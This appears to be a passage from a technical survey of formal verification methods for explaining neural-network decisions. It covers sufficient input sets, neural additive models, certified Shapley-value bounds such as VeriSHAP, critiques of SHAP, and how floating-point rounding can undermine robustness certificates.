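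A small network trained on breast cancer data illustrates the difference. With either method, the verifier proves that the first five of nine inputs can vary without changing the decision, finds a counterexample for the sixth and times out on the seventh. If the seventh input then stays fixed, the verifier proves that the eighth can also vary and times out on the ninth, which leaves the sufficient set {x6, x7, x9}. If the seventh input continues to vary, the verifier finds counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth. The sufficient set is then {x6, x7, x8, x9}, and only the status of x7 is unknown.

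The second set is more informative but larger than necessary, since the first run proved that x8 can vary while x6, x7 and x9 stay fixed. The paper's formal definition of these three-way sets rules out unnecessary inputs, so its own example does not satisfy it. "Refuted" therefore means only that the decision can change when the input varies together with the proved and unknown ones, not that the set needs the input.

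The next table compares the two treatments of timeouts on convolutional networks with about 24,600 and 230,000 ReLUs. Each query had a 60-second limit, and the averages cover ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger.

| Network and images | Timed-out inputs | Pixels in the set | Refuted | Unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, digits | Fixed | 247.8 | 0 | 247.8 | 45 min |
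| Smaller, digits | Still varying | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 min |
| Smaller, photographs | Fixed | 461.0 | 0 | 461.0 | 2.5 h |
| Smaller, photographs | Still varying | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 19 min |
| Larger, digits | Fixed | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 4 h |
| Larger, digits | Still varying | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 min |
| Larger, photographs | Fixed | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 7.1 h |
| Larger, photographs | Still varying | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 1.8 h |

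When timed-out pixels stay fixed, the search stalls because the varying region is too large for the verifier to prove anything more about it but too small for an attack to succeed. Every further pixel then runs to the one-minute time limit. If timed-out pixels continue to vary instead, the region soon becomes large enough for an attack to find counterexamples quickly.

The sets are large and hardly change in size. The larger network's sets cover more than half of a digit image's 784 pixels. With so many unknown pixels, much smaller sufficient sets may exist. These networks were trained to resist small changes, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

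### Guarding against one wrong answer

A sufficient set guarantees that the decision cannot change to any other class. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) instead let the user choose which class to guard against, using a tool called ViTaX. They do this because some errors are far more dangerous than others, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit rather than for a no-passing sign.

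ViTaX ranks the inputs by how strongly they affect the relative scores of the correct class and the named one. It then lets the top-ranked inputs vary by up to ε and holds the rest fixed. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of the named class. A binary search finds the largest number of top-ranked inputs for which the proof succeeds. In an example with 16 pixels, the proof fails for the top 16 and the top eight but succeeds for the top four, and the search ends with the top five.

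The result is almost the reverse of a sufficient set. The reported pixels are the ones that vary, and the proof guarantees that changing even the most sensitive ones does not lead to the named mistake. The network might still switch to a third class. The paper's abstract describes the reported set as minimal, although the method searches for the longest list it can prove. The proof can also fail unnecessarily, because comparing separate ranges for the two scores ignores the inputs they share.

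### Networks that add up separate inputs

Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder than verification because it requires both searching for a small enough set and checking, for each candidate, whether the decision holds for all values of the other inputs. For general networks, the number of verifier queries that known methods need can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that one type of network avoids this problem. A neural additive model gives each input its own sub-network and adds up the results:

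F(x) = b + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn).

The example network f does not have this form, because its ReLU receives the sum of x1 and x2.

Suppose the model accepts scores of 0 or more, and x is an accepted applicant. Let Δi be the most that input i can lower the score within its permitted range:

Δi = fi(xi) − min fi(x′i).

Since each sub-network depends only on its own input, the largest joint drop is the sum of the largest individual drops. A set is sufficient exactly when these drops, added over all inputs outside the set, total no more than F(x). Releasing the inputs with the smallest drops first, and stopping before the total exceeds F(x), leaves the smallest sufficient set.

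For example, suppose the score is 3.1 and the four possible drops are 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 2.5. The first three add up to 2.7, which is less than 3.1, so it is enough to fix the fourth input. If we start with the largest drop instead, 2.5 and 0.5 add up to 3.0, which leaves no room for either of the others, so two inputs have to stay fixed. Adding up separate drops would not work for g, because its inputs can substitute for each other.

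Calculating each Δi exactly can be slow, but at first only their order matters. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to bound the drops and narrow the bounds until they no longer overlap. These queries take little compute because each concerns a sub-network with a single input, and they can run in parallel. A binary search over the sorted list then finds the smallest set using about log2 n queries on the full network.

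The two baselines in the following table release inputs one at a time, as VeriX does. The table gives the average number of inputs in the set and the average time.

| Dataset | Smallest set | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00, 36 s | 16.58, 635 s | 16.27, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.76, 133 s | 12.42, 474 s | 3.82, 408 s |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5.59, 318 s | 15.60, 146 s | 9.45, 250 s |

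The minimal sets are up to four times as large as the smallest ones. On the credit data, ordering by sensitivity comes very close to the optimum but takes three times as long. On HELOC, the new method is the slowest of the three.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each sub-network's output at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether sampling is enough by replacing every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The search then took 5 to 7 seconds and produced smaller sets, but a verifier confirmed only 31 per cent of them as sufficient on the credit data and 25 per cent on HELOC. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points and so underestimate how far the output can drop.

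### Letting inputs interact

Purely additive models cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as a debt that matters more when income is low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study models that sum the outputs of sub-networks with a few inputs each. If one sub-network receives x1 and x2 and another receives x2 and x3, the drops no longer add up, because both sub-networks must use the same value of x2.

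Refaeli and colleagues state that finding the smallest sufficient set is then as hard as for general networks, even if every sub-network has at most some fixed number of inputs. To prove this, they encode a logical formula made of several terms, with one sub-network per term. The printed proof has a gap because they assume both that one term contains every variable and that no term has more than a fixed number of variables. Together, these assumptions limit the problem to a fixed size, at which it is easy. The claim may well be true, but it needs a different or corrected proof.

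They offer two ways around the difficulty. The first requires a stronger guarantee, one that holds even if each sub-network uses its own value for a shared input. In their example, the two sub-networks output −2 and 3 when x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x2 can vary freely. With separate values for x2, both outputs could be −2, for a total of −4, so the method has to keep x2 fixed. A verifier that bounds two copies of a network separately makes the same kind of error.

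In return, the drops add up again, and an optimisation solver can search for the smallest set that meets the stronger guarantee. Such a set is always sufficient in the ordinary sense but may be larger than necessary. The average set was smaller than those of both one-at-a-time baselines on four of nine datasets. Refaeli and colleagues also ran VeriX+ on the "adult" income data. Their method solved 9,665 of 9,769 examples in a median of 18 seconds, while VeriX+ solved 7,562 in a median of 332 seconds. The two methods' sets were almost the same size, at about a quarter of the inputs.

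The second way keeps the ordinary guarantee but restricts the network. It merges all sub-networks that share inputs, directly or through a chain of other sub-networks, so that no two of the resulting groups share an input. The drops of different groups then add up exactly, and the method finds the smallest possible set. The table gives its results for five of the nine datasets, with set sizes as a percentage of all inputs.

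| Dataset | Smallest set | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.5%, 867 s | 25.7%, 1,070 s | 23.7%, 1,090 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7%, 40 s | 31.5%, 1,334 s | 23.7%, 168 s |
| German Credit | 31.3%, 216 s | 66.3%, 3,064 s | 54.8%, 1,620 s |
| HELOC | 21.1%, 710 s | 55.2%, 2,991 s | 62.3%, 3,216 s |
| California Housing | 15.7%, 50 s | 16.9%, 10 s | 15.8%, 10 s |

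This works only for small groups, because the method must bound the drop for every combination of released inputs within a group. A group of four inputs has 16 combinations, and one of six has 64. On data about bicycle rentals, Refaeli and colleagues raised the number of inputs per sub-network from two to three and then four, with groups of up to four, five and six inputs respectively. Accuracy rose from 91.6 to 91.8 and then 93.0 per cent. The average time rose from 243 to 914 seconds, and in the last case the method produced a usable set within an hour for only 31.8 per cent of examples.

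Small groups can also arise without the designer imposing them. For two medical datasets, the researchers trained an ordinary network, detected its most important interactions and built an additive model using only those. No group had more than four inputs, and the method solved every example. Accuracy fell from 75.3 to 72.7 per cent on the diabetes data and from 86.9 to 83.6 per cent on the heart disease data.

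Exhaustive search shows how much larger the sets must be to give the stronger guarantee, at least on small problems. On the diabetes data, which has eight inputs, the smallest ordinary sets averaged 0.62 inputs and the strong ones 0.82. The benchmark is not entirely reliable. On the California Housing data, two exact methods both finished all 4,128 examples but produced averages of 1.26 and 1.17, which should have been the same.

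For one heart patient, whom the model classed as healthy, the strong method found a set of five inputs: chest-pain type, resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of one ECG segment and thalassaemia status. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that no set of four or fewer inputs is sufficient. Their search proves this only for the stronger guarantee, so a smaller ordinary set may exist. For the same patient, releasing inputs one at a time in order of sensitivity gave a set of eight that did not include thalassaemia status. Both sets guarantee the same decision, so an input's absence from a sufficient set does not show that the network ignores it.

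## Bounds on an input's Shapley value

A sufficient set either contains an input or leaves it out. People who want a number for each input often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method and software tool based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value averages an input's contribution over all subsets of the other inputs.

The number of coalitions doubles with each added input, so sixty inputs form more than 10¹⁸. For networks, SHAP therefore usually samples coalitions, and its results come without a guarantee. A verifier can instead bound an input's contribution to a very large number of coalitions at once, which gives proven lower and upper bounds on the input's Shapley value.

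### The formula

Let x be the point to explain and n the number of inputs. The value function v(S) is the network's average output when the inputs in a coalition S keep their values from x and the others come from each entry of a background dataset in turn. The marginal contribution of input i to a coalition S that does not contain it is

Δi(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

The Shapley value is the weighted sum of these contributions over all coalitions of the other inputs:

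φi = Σ λ(|S|)·Δi(S), with λ(k) = 1/(n·C(n − 1, k)).

Here C(n − 1, k) is the number of coalitions with k members, so each coalition size has a total weight of 1/n. With three inputs, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each coalition of one has 1/6, and the coalition of two has 1/3. The Shapley values of all inputs add up to the output at x minus the average output on the background data.

The Shapley value of input i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions. Each marginal contribution is itself an average of the effects of changing input i from a background value to its value in x while the other inputs stay fixed. The weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value lies between the smallest and largest of these effects. Certified bounds on the effects therefore also bound the Shapley value, though often loosely. For f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2 at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the background,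 the Shapley value is bounded between 0 and 1 for x1 and between 1 and 2 for x2.

### Why exact values are hard to compute

The direct method for computing exact Shapley values evaluates every coalition of inputs on every background entry. No known method avoids exponential time on all networks, because the problem is #P-hard. A fast method could also be used to count the solutions of any 3SAT formula quickly, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

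A construction from a 3SAT formula with p variables shows the connection. Each variable gets two inputs, one for the variable and one for its negation. A ReLU network G outputs 1 if the two inputs of every pair differ and all clauses hold, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The output to explain is ReLU(G + t − 1), where t is an additional input, at the point where every input is 1, with a background of all zeros.

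Each coalition of the other inputs now stands for one combination of zeros and ones. Adding t to it raises the output by 1 if the combination solves the puzzle and by 0 otherwise. Every solution sets exactly p of the 2p inputs to 1, so all solutions have the same weight, and

φt = (number of solutions)/((2p + 1)·C(2p, p)).

With three statements the denominator is 140, so a Shapley value of 5/140 means the puzzle has five solutions. Like the hardness result for verification, this one describes the worst case, and Shapley values can be much easier to compute for particular networks.

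### What sampling leaves uncertain

KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, evaluates the value function on a sample of coalitions and estimates the Shapley values from the results by weighted regression. Boetius and colleagues point out that one run does not show how much the estimate varies. Repeated runs show the variation, but this does not bound the Shapley value, because the network may behave differently on coalitions that no run has sampled.

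Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for decision trees, which allows a direct check of the SHAP tool's output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the two on 3,200 cases from six datasets with yes-or-no inputs. The tool ordered all inputs correctly in only 113 cases, or 3.5 per cent. In about 30 per cent of cases, it ordered more than eight pairs of inputs wrongly.

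Sampling coalitions may not account for all of this error, because the tool also used a random sample of the possible inputs, while the exact values averaged over all of them. The number of wrongly ordered pairs also does not measure the size of the errors, since the Shapley values in such a pair may be nearly equal.

### Bounding many coalitions at once

VeriSHAP, the algorithm that Boetius and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies branch and bound to coalitions. A branch consists of all coalitions that include certain inputs and exclude certain others, while the remaining inputs are undecided. To enclose the Shapley value of input i, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

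1. Start with one branch that contains every coalition of the other inputs.
2. Use a verifier's bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on Δi that hold for every coalition in the branch.
3. Multiply both limits by the branch's total weight, and add up the results over all branches.
4. If the enclosure is too wide, choose a branch and an undecided input, and split the branch into coalitions with that input and coalitions without it.

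Bound propagation works on numbers rather than sets, so VeriSHAP gives each input j a mask mj, which is 1 if the input is present and 0 if absent. The network receives mj·xj + (1 − mj)·zj, where zj is the background value. For an undecided input, the verifier lets the mask take any value from 0 to 1. The marginal contribution of input i is the output of a difference network, whose two copies share every mask except mi.

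Letting masks take fractional values could loosen the bounds, since a coalition either includes an input or excludes it. Boetius and colleagues measured this on three datasets with 12 to 20 inputs and found that it had almost no effect, and that nearly all the looseness came from bound propagation.

The method also needs the total weight of a branch without listing its coalitions. If the branch includes r inputs and has decided s inputs in all, its weight is

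Λ = 1/((s + 1)·C(s, r)).

This follows from another way of drawing a coalition with the Shapley weights, which is to pick a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and then let each of the other inputs join independently with probability t. The probability that the r included inputs all join and the s − r excluded ones all stay out is tʳ·(1 − t)ˢ⁻ʳ, and averaging this over t gives Λ. Λ therefore doesn't depend on the total number of inputs. After a split, the half that includes the new input gets (r + 1)/(s + 2) of the old weight, and the other half gets the rest.

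The first theorem states that the enclosure is sound. In every branch the true contributions lie between the two limits, and all weights are positive, so

Σ Λ·(lower limit) ≤ φi ≤ Σ Λ·(upper limit),

where both sums run over all branches. The second theorem states that the search terminates. After enough splits, each branch contains a single coalition, for which bound propagation gives the exact contribution. The two sums are then equal. It follows that the search can also reach any chosen precision, but it may need up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ branches for one input.

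### The calculation on f

At (1, 1), with background (0, 0), the network receives the masks themselves. When x1 joins, its contribution is

f(1, m2) − f(0, m2) = 2·m2 − m2 = m2.

| Branch | Weight | Contribution of x1 | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 undecided | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| x2 absent | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x2 present | ½ | 1 | ½ |

The first row gives the bounds [0, 1] for the Shapley value of x1. One split replaces that row with the other two, which add up to exactly 0.5. For x2, the contribution is 1 + m1, so the first bounds are [1, 2]. Splitting on x1 then gives ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5.

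With more inputs, the search can avoid checking every coalition. One example is the unit ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 9) at the point where every input is 1, with a background of zeros. The contribution of x1 is 1 if all nine other inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Once a branch excludes one of them, interval bounds prove that x1 contributes nothing there, so the branch needs no more splits. This leaves only the branch that has included every input so far. After k splits, its weight is 1/(k + 1), so the upper limit on x1's Shapley value falls from 1 to ½, then ⅓, and reaches the exact value of 1/10 after nine splits. The search ends with ten branches, while a full enumeration would check 512 coalitions.

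### Linear models and shared branches

In a linear model with weight wi on input i, the input contributes wi times the difference between xi and its average background value to every coalition. Linear bound propagation is exact on linear functions, so the first branch gives the exact Shapley value, however many inputs there are. The bounds also become exact for a ReLU network once each branch lies within one linear piece.

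The search ends only once the contribution is constant in each branch, as it is when both runs stay within the same linear piece. Boetius and colleagues also write that it ends once the contribution is a linear function of the masks in each branch, but in the calculation on f, the contribution of x1 is m2, which is linear, and the first enclosure is still [0, 1].

Running a separate search for each input repeats much of the work. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm therefore divides the coalitions of all n inputs into branches and bounds the value function v in each branch, rather than any one input's contribution. It then combines these bounds into an enclosure of every input's Shapley value at once.

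This loses the advantage of bounding the difference directly. In f, v lies between 0 and 2 over all coalitions, so the first enclosure for x1 is [−2, 2] instead of [0, 1]. Splitting on x2 narrows it to [−½, ½], and then splitting on x1 gives the exact values for both inputs. The guarantee for linear models no longer holds either, because a linear model's output still varies from coalition to coalition.

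### Run times on trained networks

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, which evaluates every coalition. They trained a small network on each of several public datasets and explained ten test cases per network, using 100 background entries. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means the half-width of every enclosure was at most 10% of the output being explained. A dash means the program ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

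| Dataset | Inputs | Hidden layers | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German (credit) | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default (credit cards) | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
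| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 s | – | – |

ExactSHAP was faster wherever it finished. From 22 inputs on, it ran out of graphics processor memory, so the comparison does not show how long an enumeration that used less memory would take. If the 9 seconds for 20 inputs grew in proportion to the number of coalitions, 25 inputs would take about five minutes, roughly what VeriSHAP needed. VeriSHAP's advantage is clearer in the last rows, where there are too many coalitions for any program to enumerate in a reasonable time.

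However, the bounds in those rows are coarse. With sixty inputs, an equal share of the output would be less than 2 per cent, so an error of up to 10 per cent could hide most of the differences between inputs. In a separate test on one sonar case, VeriSHAP reduced the half-width of the bounds to 1.13 per cent within 400 seconds. On three further datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 inputs, it did not reach tight bounds.

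The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to the running time. The width of the first enclosure is a better guide. It correlated strongly with the number of branches the search later needed (r = 0.956 on logarithmic scales), so a user can often tell at the start whether the search is likely to succeed.

Choosing a bounding method involves a trade-off similar to the one in ordinary verification. VeriSHAP uses CROWN-IBP, which combines linear and interval bounds. Plain intervals reached exact values sooner but gave much wider enclosures when the search had to stop early. On a case from the Auto data, they took 257 seconds, compared with 315 for CROWN-IBP. On a case from the Steel data, the half-width after stopping early was 17.7 per cent of the output with intervals and 1.52 per cent with CROWN-IBP. Full CROWN ran out of memory on every network in this test.

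Larger networks do not necessarily need more splits. Boetius and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of between one and 32,768 units on the Mushroom data, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of these networks classified every mushroom correctly, so they probably computed similar functions. The type of unit made more difference. With eight hidden units, computing exact Shapley values took 25 seconds for ReLU and 670 seconds for tanh.

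The largest problem VeriSHAP solved exactly had more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten "2" into an 8 × 8 grid, treated each of the 64 squares as one input and explained the network's score for "4". When squares left out of a coalition were replaced with black, VeriSHAP found all 64 Shapley values in 34 seconds. It could do so because the score was constant across many coalitions. One likely reason is that much of a digit image is already black, so replacing those squares changes nothing.

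### What the exact values showed about the estimators

Boetius and colleagues then ran estimators on three datasets, the ones with the most inputs among those for which they had exact values. They raised the number of samples until the graphics processor's memory was full and repeated each run 100 times to measure how much the estimates varied. Neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR, a newer estimator, matched VeriSHAP's accuracy within that memory limit.

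| Dataset | KernelSHAP, 100 runs | TreeMSR, 100 runs | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 346 s | 895 s | 25 s |
| Default | 123 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 351 s | 341 s | 316 s |

A single run of an estimator took about 1 to 9 seconds on average, so estimators are still faster for a rough answer. VeriSHAP becomes competitive when the user also needs to know how far off the answer could be.

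The exact values also made it possible to compare the estimators with each other on networks with more inputs than before. LeverageSHAP, which chooses its sample of coalitions differently, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, as earlier tests with fewer inputs had suggested. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, which earlier tests on tree-based models had not shown.

### Irrelevant inputs with high Shapley values

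Even an exact Shapley value may not measure what its user has in mind. A set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if fixing their values guarantees it, whatever permitted values the other inputs take. Huang and Marques-Silva call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant input never needs to be fixed to guarantee the decision or changed to alter it. Yet Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant inputs and 0 for relevant ones.

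Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The output equals x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and fixing x1 and x2 guarantees this, so x3 is irrelevant. But if the background is all eight input combinations, x3 has a Shapley value of 1/8. It contributes nothing to coalitions that contain x1. When x1 is absent, half of the background entries set it to 0, and x3 then determines the output. As a result, x3 contributes 1/4 to both the empty coalition and {x2}. These coalitions have weights 1/3 and 1/6, so the Shapley value is 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/4 = 1/8.

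At (1, 1, 1), all three inputs are relevant, but the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Adding x1 raises the average output by ¼ if only x2 is present and lowers it by ¼ if only x3 is present, and these contributions cancel.

An irrelevant input can even have the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a function of four inputs that outputs 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing the first three inputs at 1 guarantees that output, so x4 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while the three relevant inputs each have a value of −0.12.

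The paper proves that such functions exist for any number of inputs from four upwards, but this does not show that trained networks often behave this way. For the mildest failure, an irrelevant input with a nonzero value, its lower bound on the number of such functions is only about the square root of the number of all yes-or-no functions, a share that shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. The paper describes its bounds as loose, so the true share could be much larger.

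Whether the examples refute Shapley values depends on what the values are used for. In the last example, the output is always 0 when x4 = 0 and averages 3/8 when x4 = 1. The positive Shapley value of x4 correctly reflects that x4 = 1 raises the average output. But it misleads someone who takes it to mean that x4 is a reason for the decision or that changing x4 would change the decision.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that earlier work on Shapley explanations claimed a value of 0 for any input without influence on the prediction. This is true of an input that the network never uses, since all its marginal contributions are 0. But the network does use x4, since changing it from 0 to 1 at (0, 1, 1, x4) changes the output from 0 to 1. Relevance concerns the decision at one point, while the value function also averages over points where the other inputs are different.

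### Changing the value function

In later work from the same group, *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argued that Shapley's averaging is sound and that the problem lies entirely in the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a replacement value function, where v(S) is 1 if the set of inputs S is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. An input then contributes only where adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient.

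An irrelevant input never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its Shapley value is always 0. A relevant input does this for at least one set, and its contribution is never negative because adding inputs to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Its Shapley value is therefore always positive. In the four-input example, x4 gets 0 and the other three get ⅓ each.

This repair discards information about how much each input changes the output. Suppose again that a lender accepts applications when f exceeds 0.9. At (1, 1), {x2} is sufficient and {x1} is not, so the new values are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. But lowering x1 from 1 to 0 would halve the score, which an applicant close to another threshold might want to know.

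The repaired values can also be harder to compute. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time to compute, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that any value function that respects relevance is unlikely to be fast, even for these circuits. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a small change to the SHAP tool that adds almost no running time but removes only some of the failures.

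Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and say they do not aim to defend the foundations of SHAP. They name other value functions as future work. VeriSHAP's branches would suit the one based on sufficiency, because two verifier queries can show that all or none of the coalitions in a branch are sufficient. All of them are if the branch's included inputs are sufficient alone, and none are if all inputs except its excluded ones are still insufficient.

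Shapley values also depend on how the value function treats correlated inputs. VeriSHAP fills in absent inputs independently of the present ones. An alternative is to average the network's output only over cases that match the present inputs. Suppose a network outputs x1 and ignores x2, but the two are always equal in the data, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1), VeriSHAP's value function gives x1 a Shapley value of ½ and x2 a value of 0. The alternative gives each ¼, because knowing x2 reveals x1. An input that the network provably ignores can therefore have a nonzero Shapley value under the alternative.

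### Changing the background

The result also depends on the background data, even when the value function stays the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is −½ when x2 is 0 and 1½ when x2 is 1. At (1, 1), only a change to x1 can alter the output, yet x1 has a Shapley value of 0 and x2 has a Shapley value of ¼.

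Those values use all four combinations as the background. Calculating the Shapley values for each combination separately shows where they come from:

| Background | Output there | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −½ | ½ | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1½ | −½ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all four | ¾ | 0 | ¼ |

The Shapley value of 0 for x1 is the average of a positive and a negative value. When the input is compared with (0, 1), x1 accounts for the whole difference in output, which agrees with its relevance. When the input is compared with (0, 0), the value for x2 is twice the value for x1.

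Changing the background can also reverse the ranking of f's inputs. At (1, 1), x2 has three times the Shapley value of x1 when the background is (0, 0). If the background is (0, 1), x2 already has its background value, so x1 has a Shapley value of 1 and x2 has 0. A verifier can prove both results exactly. The user needs the first result to compare the applicant with someone at (0, 0), and the second to compare the applicant with someone at (0, 1).

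## When bounds justify saying that one input matters more than another

People often use bounds on influence to compare inputs. If a verifier certifies a larger influence for income than for age, an auditor may conclude that the lender's system depends more on income. That conclusion rests on five premises, and any of them can be false even when the proofs contain no error:

1. The bounds hold for the program that runs, not only for an idealised version of it.
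2. The bounds are tight enough to separate the two inputs.
3. The two inputs vary over comparable ranges.
4. The contexts behind the bounds can occur.
5. The bounds concern the quantity that the question is about.

### Rounding in the program that runs

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks compute in floating point, for example with 32 bits per number (float32), and round intermediate results.

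Rounding error can be large compared with the values that matter. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Suppose a network adds 1,000,000 to x1 in one layer and subtracts it again in the next. In exact arithmetic the result is x1, so a verifier certifies a rate of exactly 1. In float32, raising the input from 0.03 to 0.04 raises the output from 0 to 0.0625, about six times as much. Raising the input further, from 0.04 to 0.09, leaves the output at 0.0625. The certified upper and lower bounds on the influence of x1 are therefore both wrong for the float32 program.

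Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such failures in Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which bounds a network's sensitivity by one Lipschitz constant for all inputs. Failures seemed hard to find because the certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness, calculates in exact fractions, and overestimates the network's sensitivity, which leaves some room for rounding error. A counterexample is a pair of images that the certifier guarantees will get the same class but that the float32 network classifies differently.

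Murray stopped searching after finding 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers. The search moved from a test image across the boundary to another class, then closed in on the boundary from both sides. The distances involved were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, they grew to between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the distances people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample.

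This changed once Murray let an adversary choose the weights. As in the example with x1, the adversary adds a large constant to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancels it in the output layer. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on such constants, so the certifier still issues almost the same certificates. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the other two lost less than two percentage points. The table counts certified test images for which the search then found a counterexample, so the true numbers may be higher.

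| Images | Certified distance | False certificates | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| Photographs | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Murray's method keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs at every point within the certified distance. It rejects all the certificates that the counterexamples refute. Except on the photographs, it rejects few correct ones.

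The same correction works for effects. If rounding moves the output by at most E anywhere in the region, the program's effects can lie up to 2E outside the certified limits, because an effect is the difference between two outputs. The ranking also holds for the program if the proved minimum effect of one input exceeds the proved maximum effect of another by more than 4E.

Verifiers can contain bugs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that eight of 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, many because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof.

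The organisers also changed how they treat rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample overrules a proof only if, when the organisers run the network themselves, it meets every condition exactly. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

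### Comparing two upper bounds

Because a certified upper bound may be an overestimate, comparing the upper bounds for two inputs may compare only their looseness. Take the network

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − ½) − ReLU(x1 − ½) + 0.3·x2,

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The two ReLUs cancel, so the network ignores x1. But a method that bounds each ReLU's slope separately places the rate in x1 between −1 and 1. This certifies an effect of at most 1 for x1 and at most 0.3 for x2, so a ranking by upper bounds puts the ignored input first.

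Proving that input A has a larger maximum effect than input B requires a lower limit on A's maximum effect that exceeds the upper limit on B's. A witness can supply the lower limit. In h, moving x2 from 0 to 1 gives a witness of 0.3, which is below the bound of 1 for x1, so these results don't prove a ranking. If the verifier splits the range of x1 at ½, the bound for x1 falls to 0, and the same witness then proves that x2 has the larger maximum effect. A witness is not enough to prove that A's effect is larger in every context, because A's smallest spread over all contexts must exceed B's largest.

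The number of proofs doesn't measure influence either. Shi and colleagues' method proved for far more people that the income score rises with working hours than that it rises with capital gains. This shows that the method succeeded more often for working hours, not that working hours have the larger effect.

It can help to compare two inputs directly instead of bounding each on its own. In the example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2, raising x1 by d raises the output by between 0 and d, and raising x2 by d raises it by between d and 2d. These ranges meet at d, so they leave open whether the two effects can be equal. But either change raises the ReLU's sum by the same amount, so

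f(x1, x2 + d) − f(x1 + d, x2) = d.

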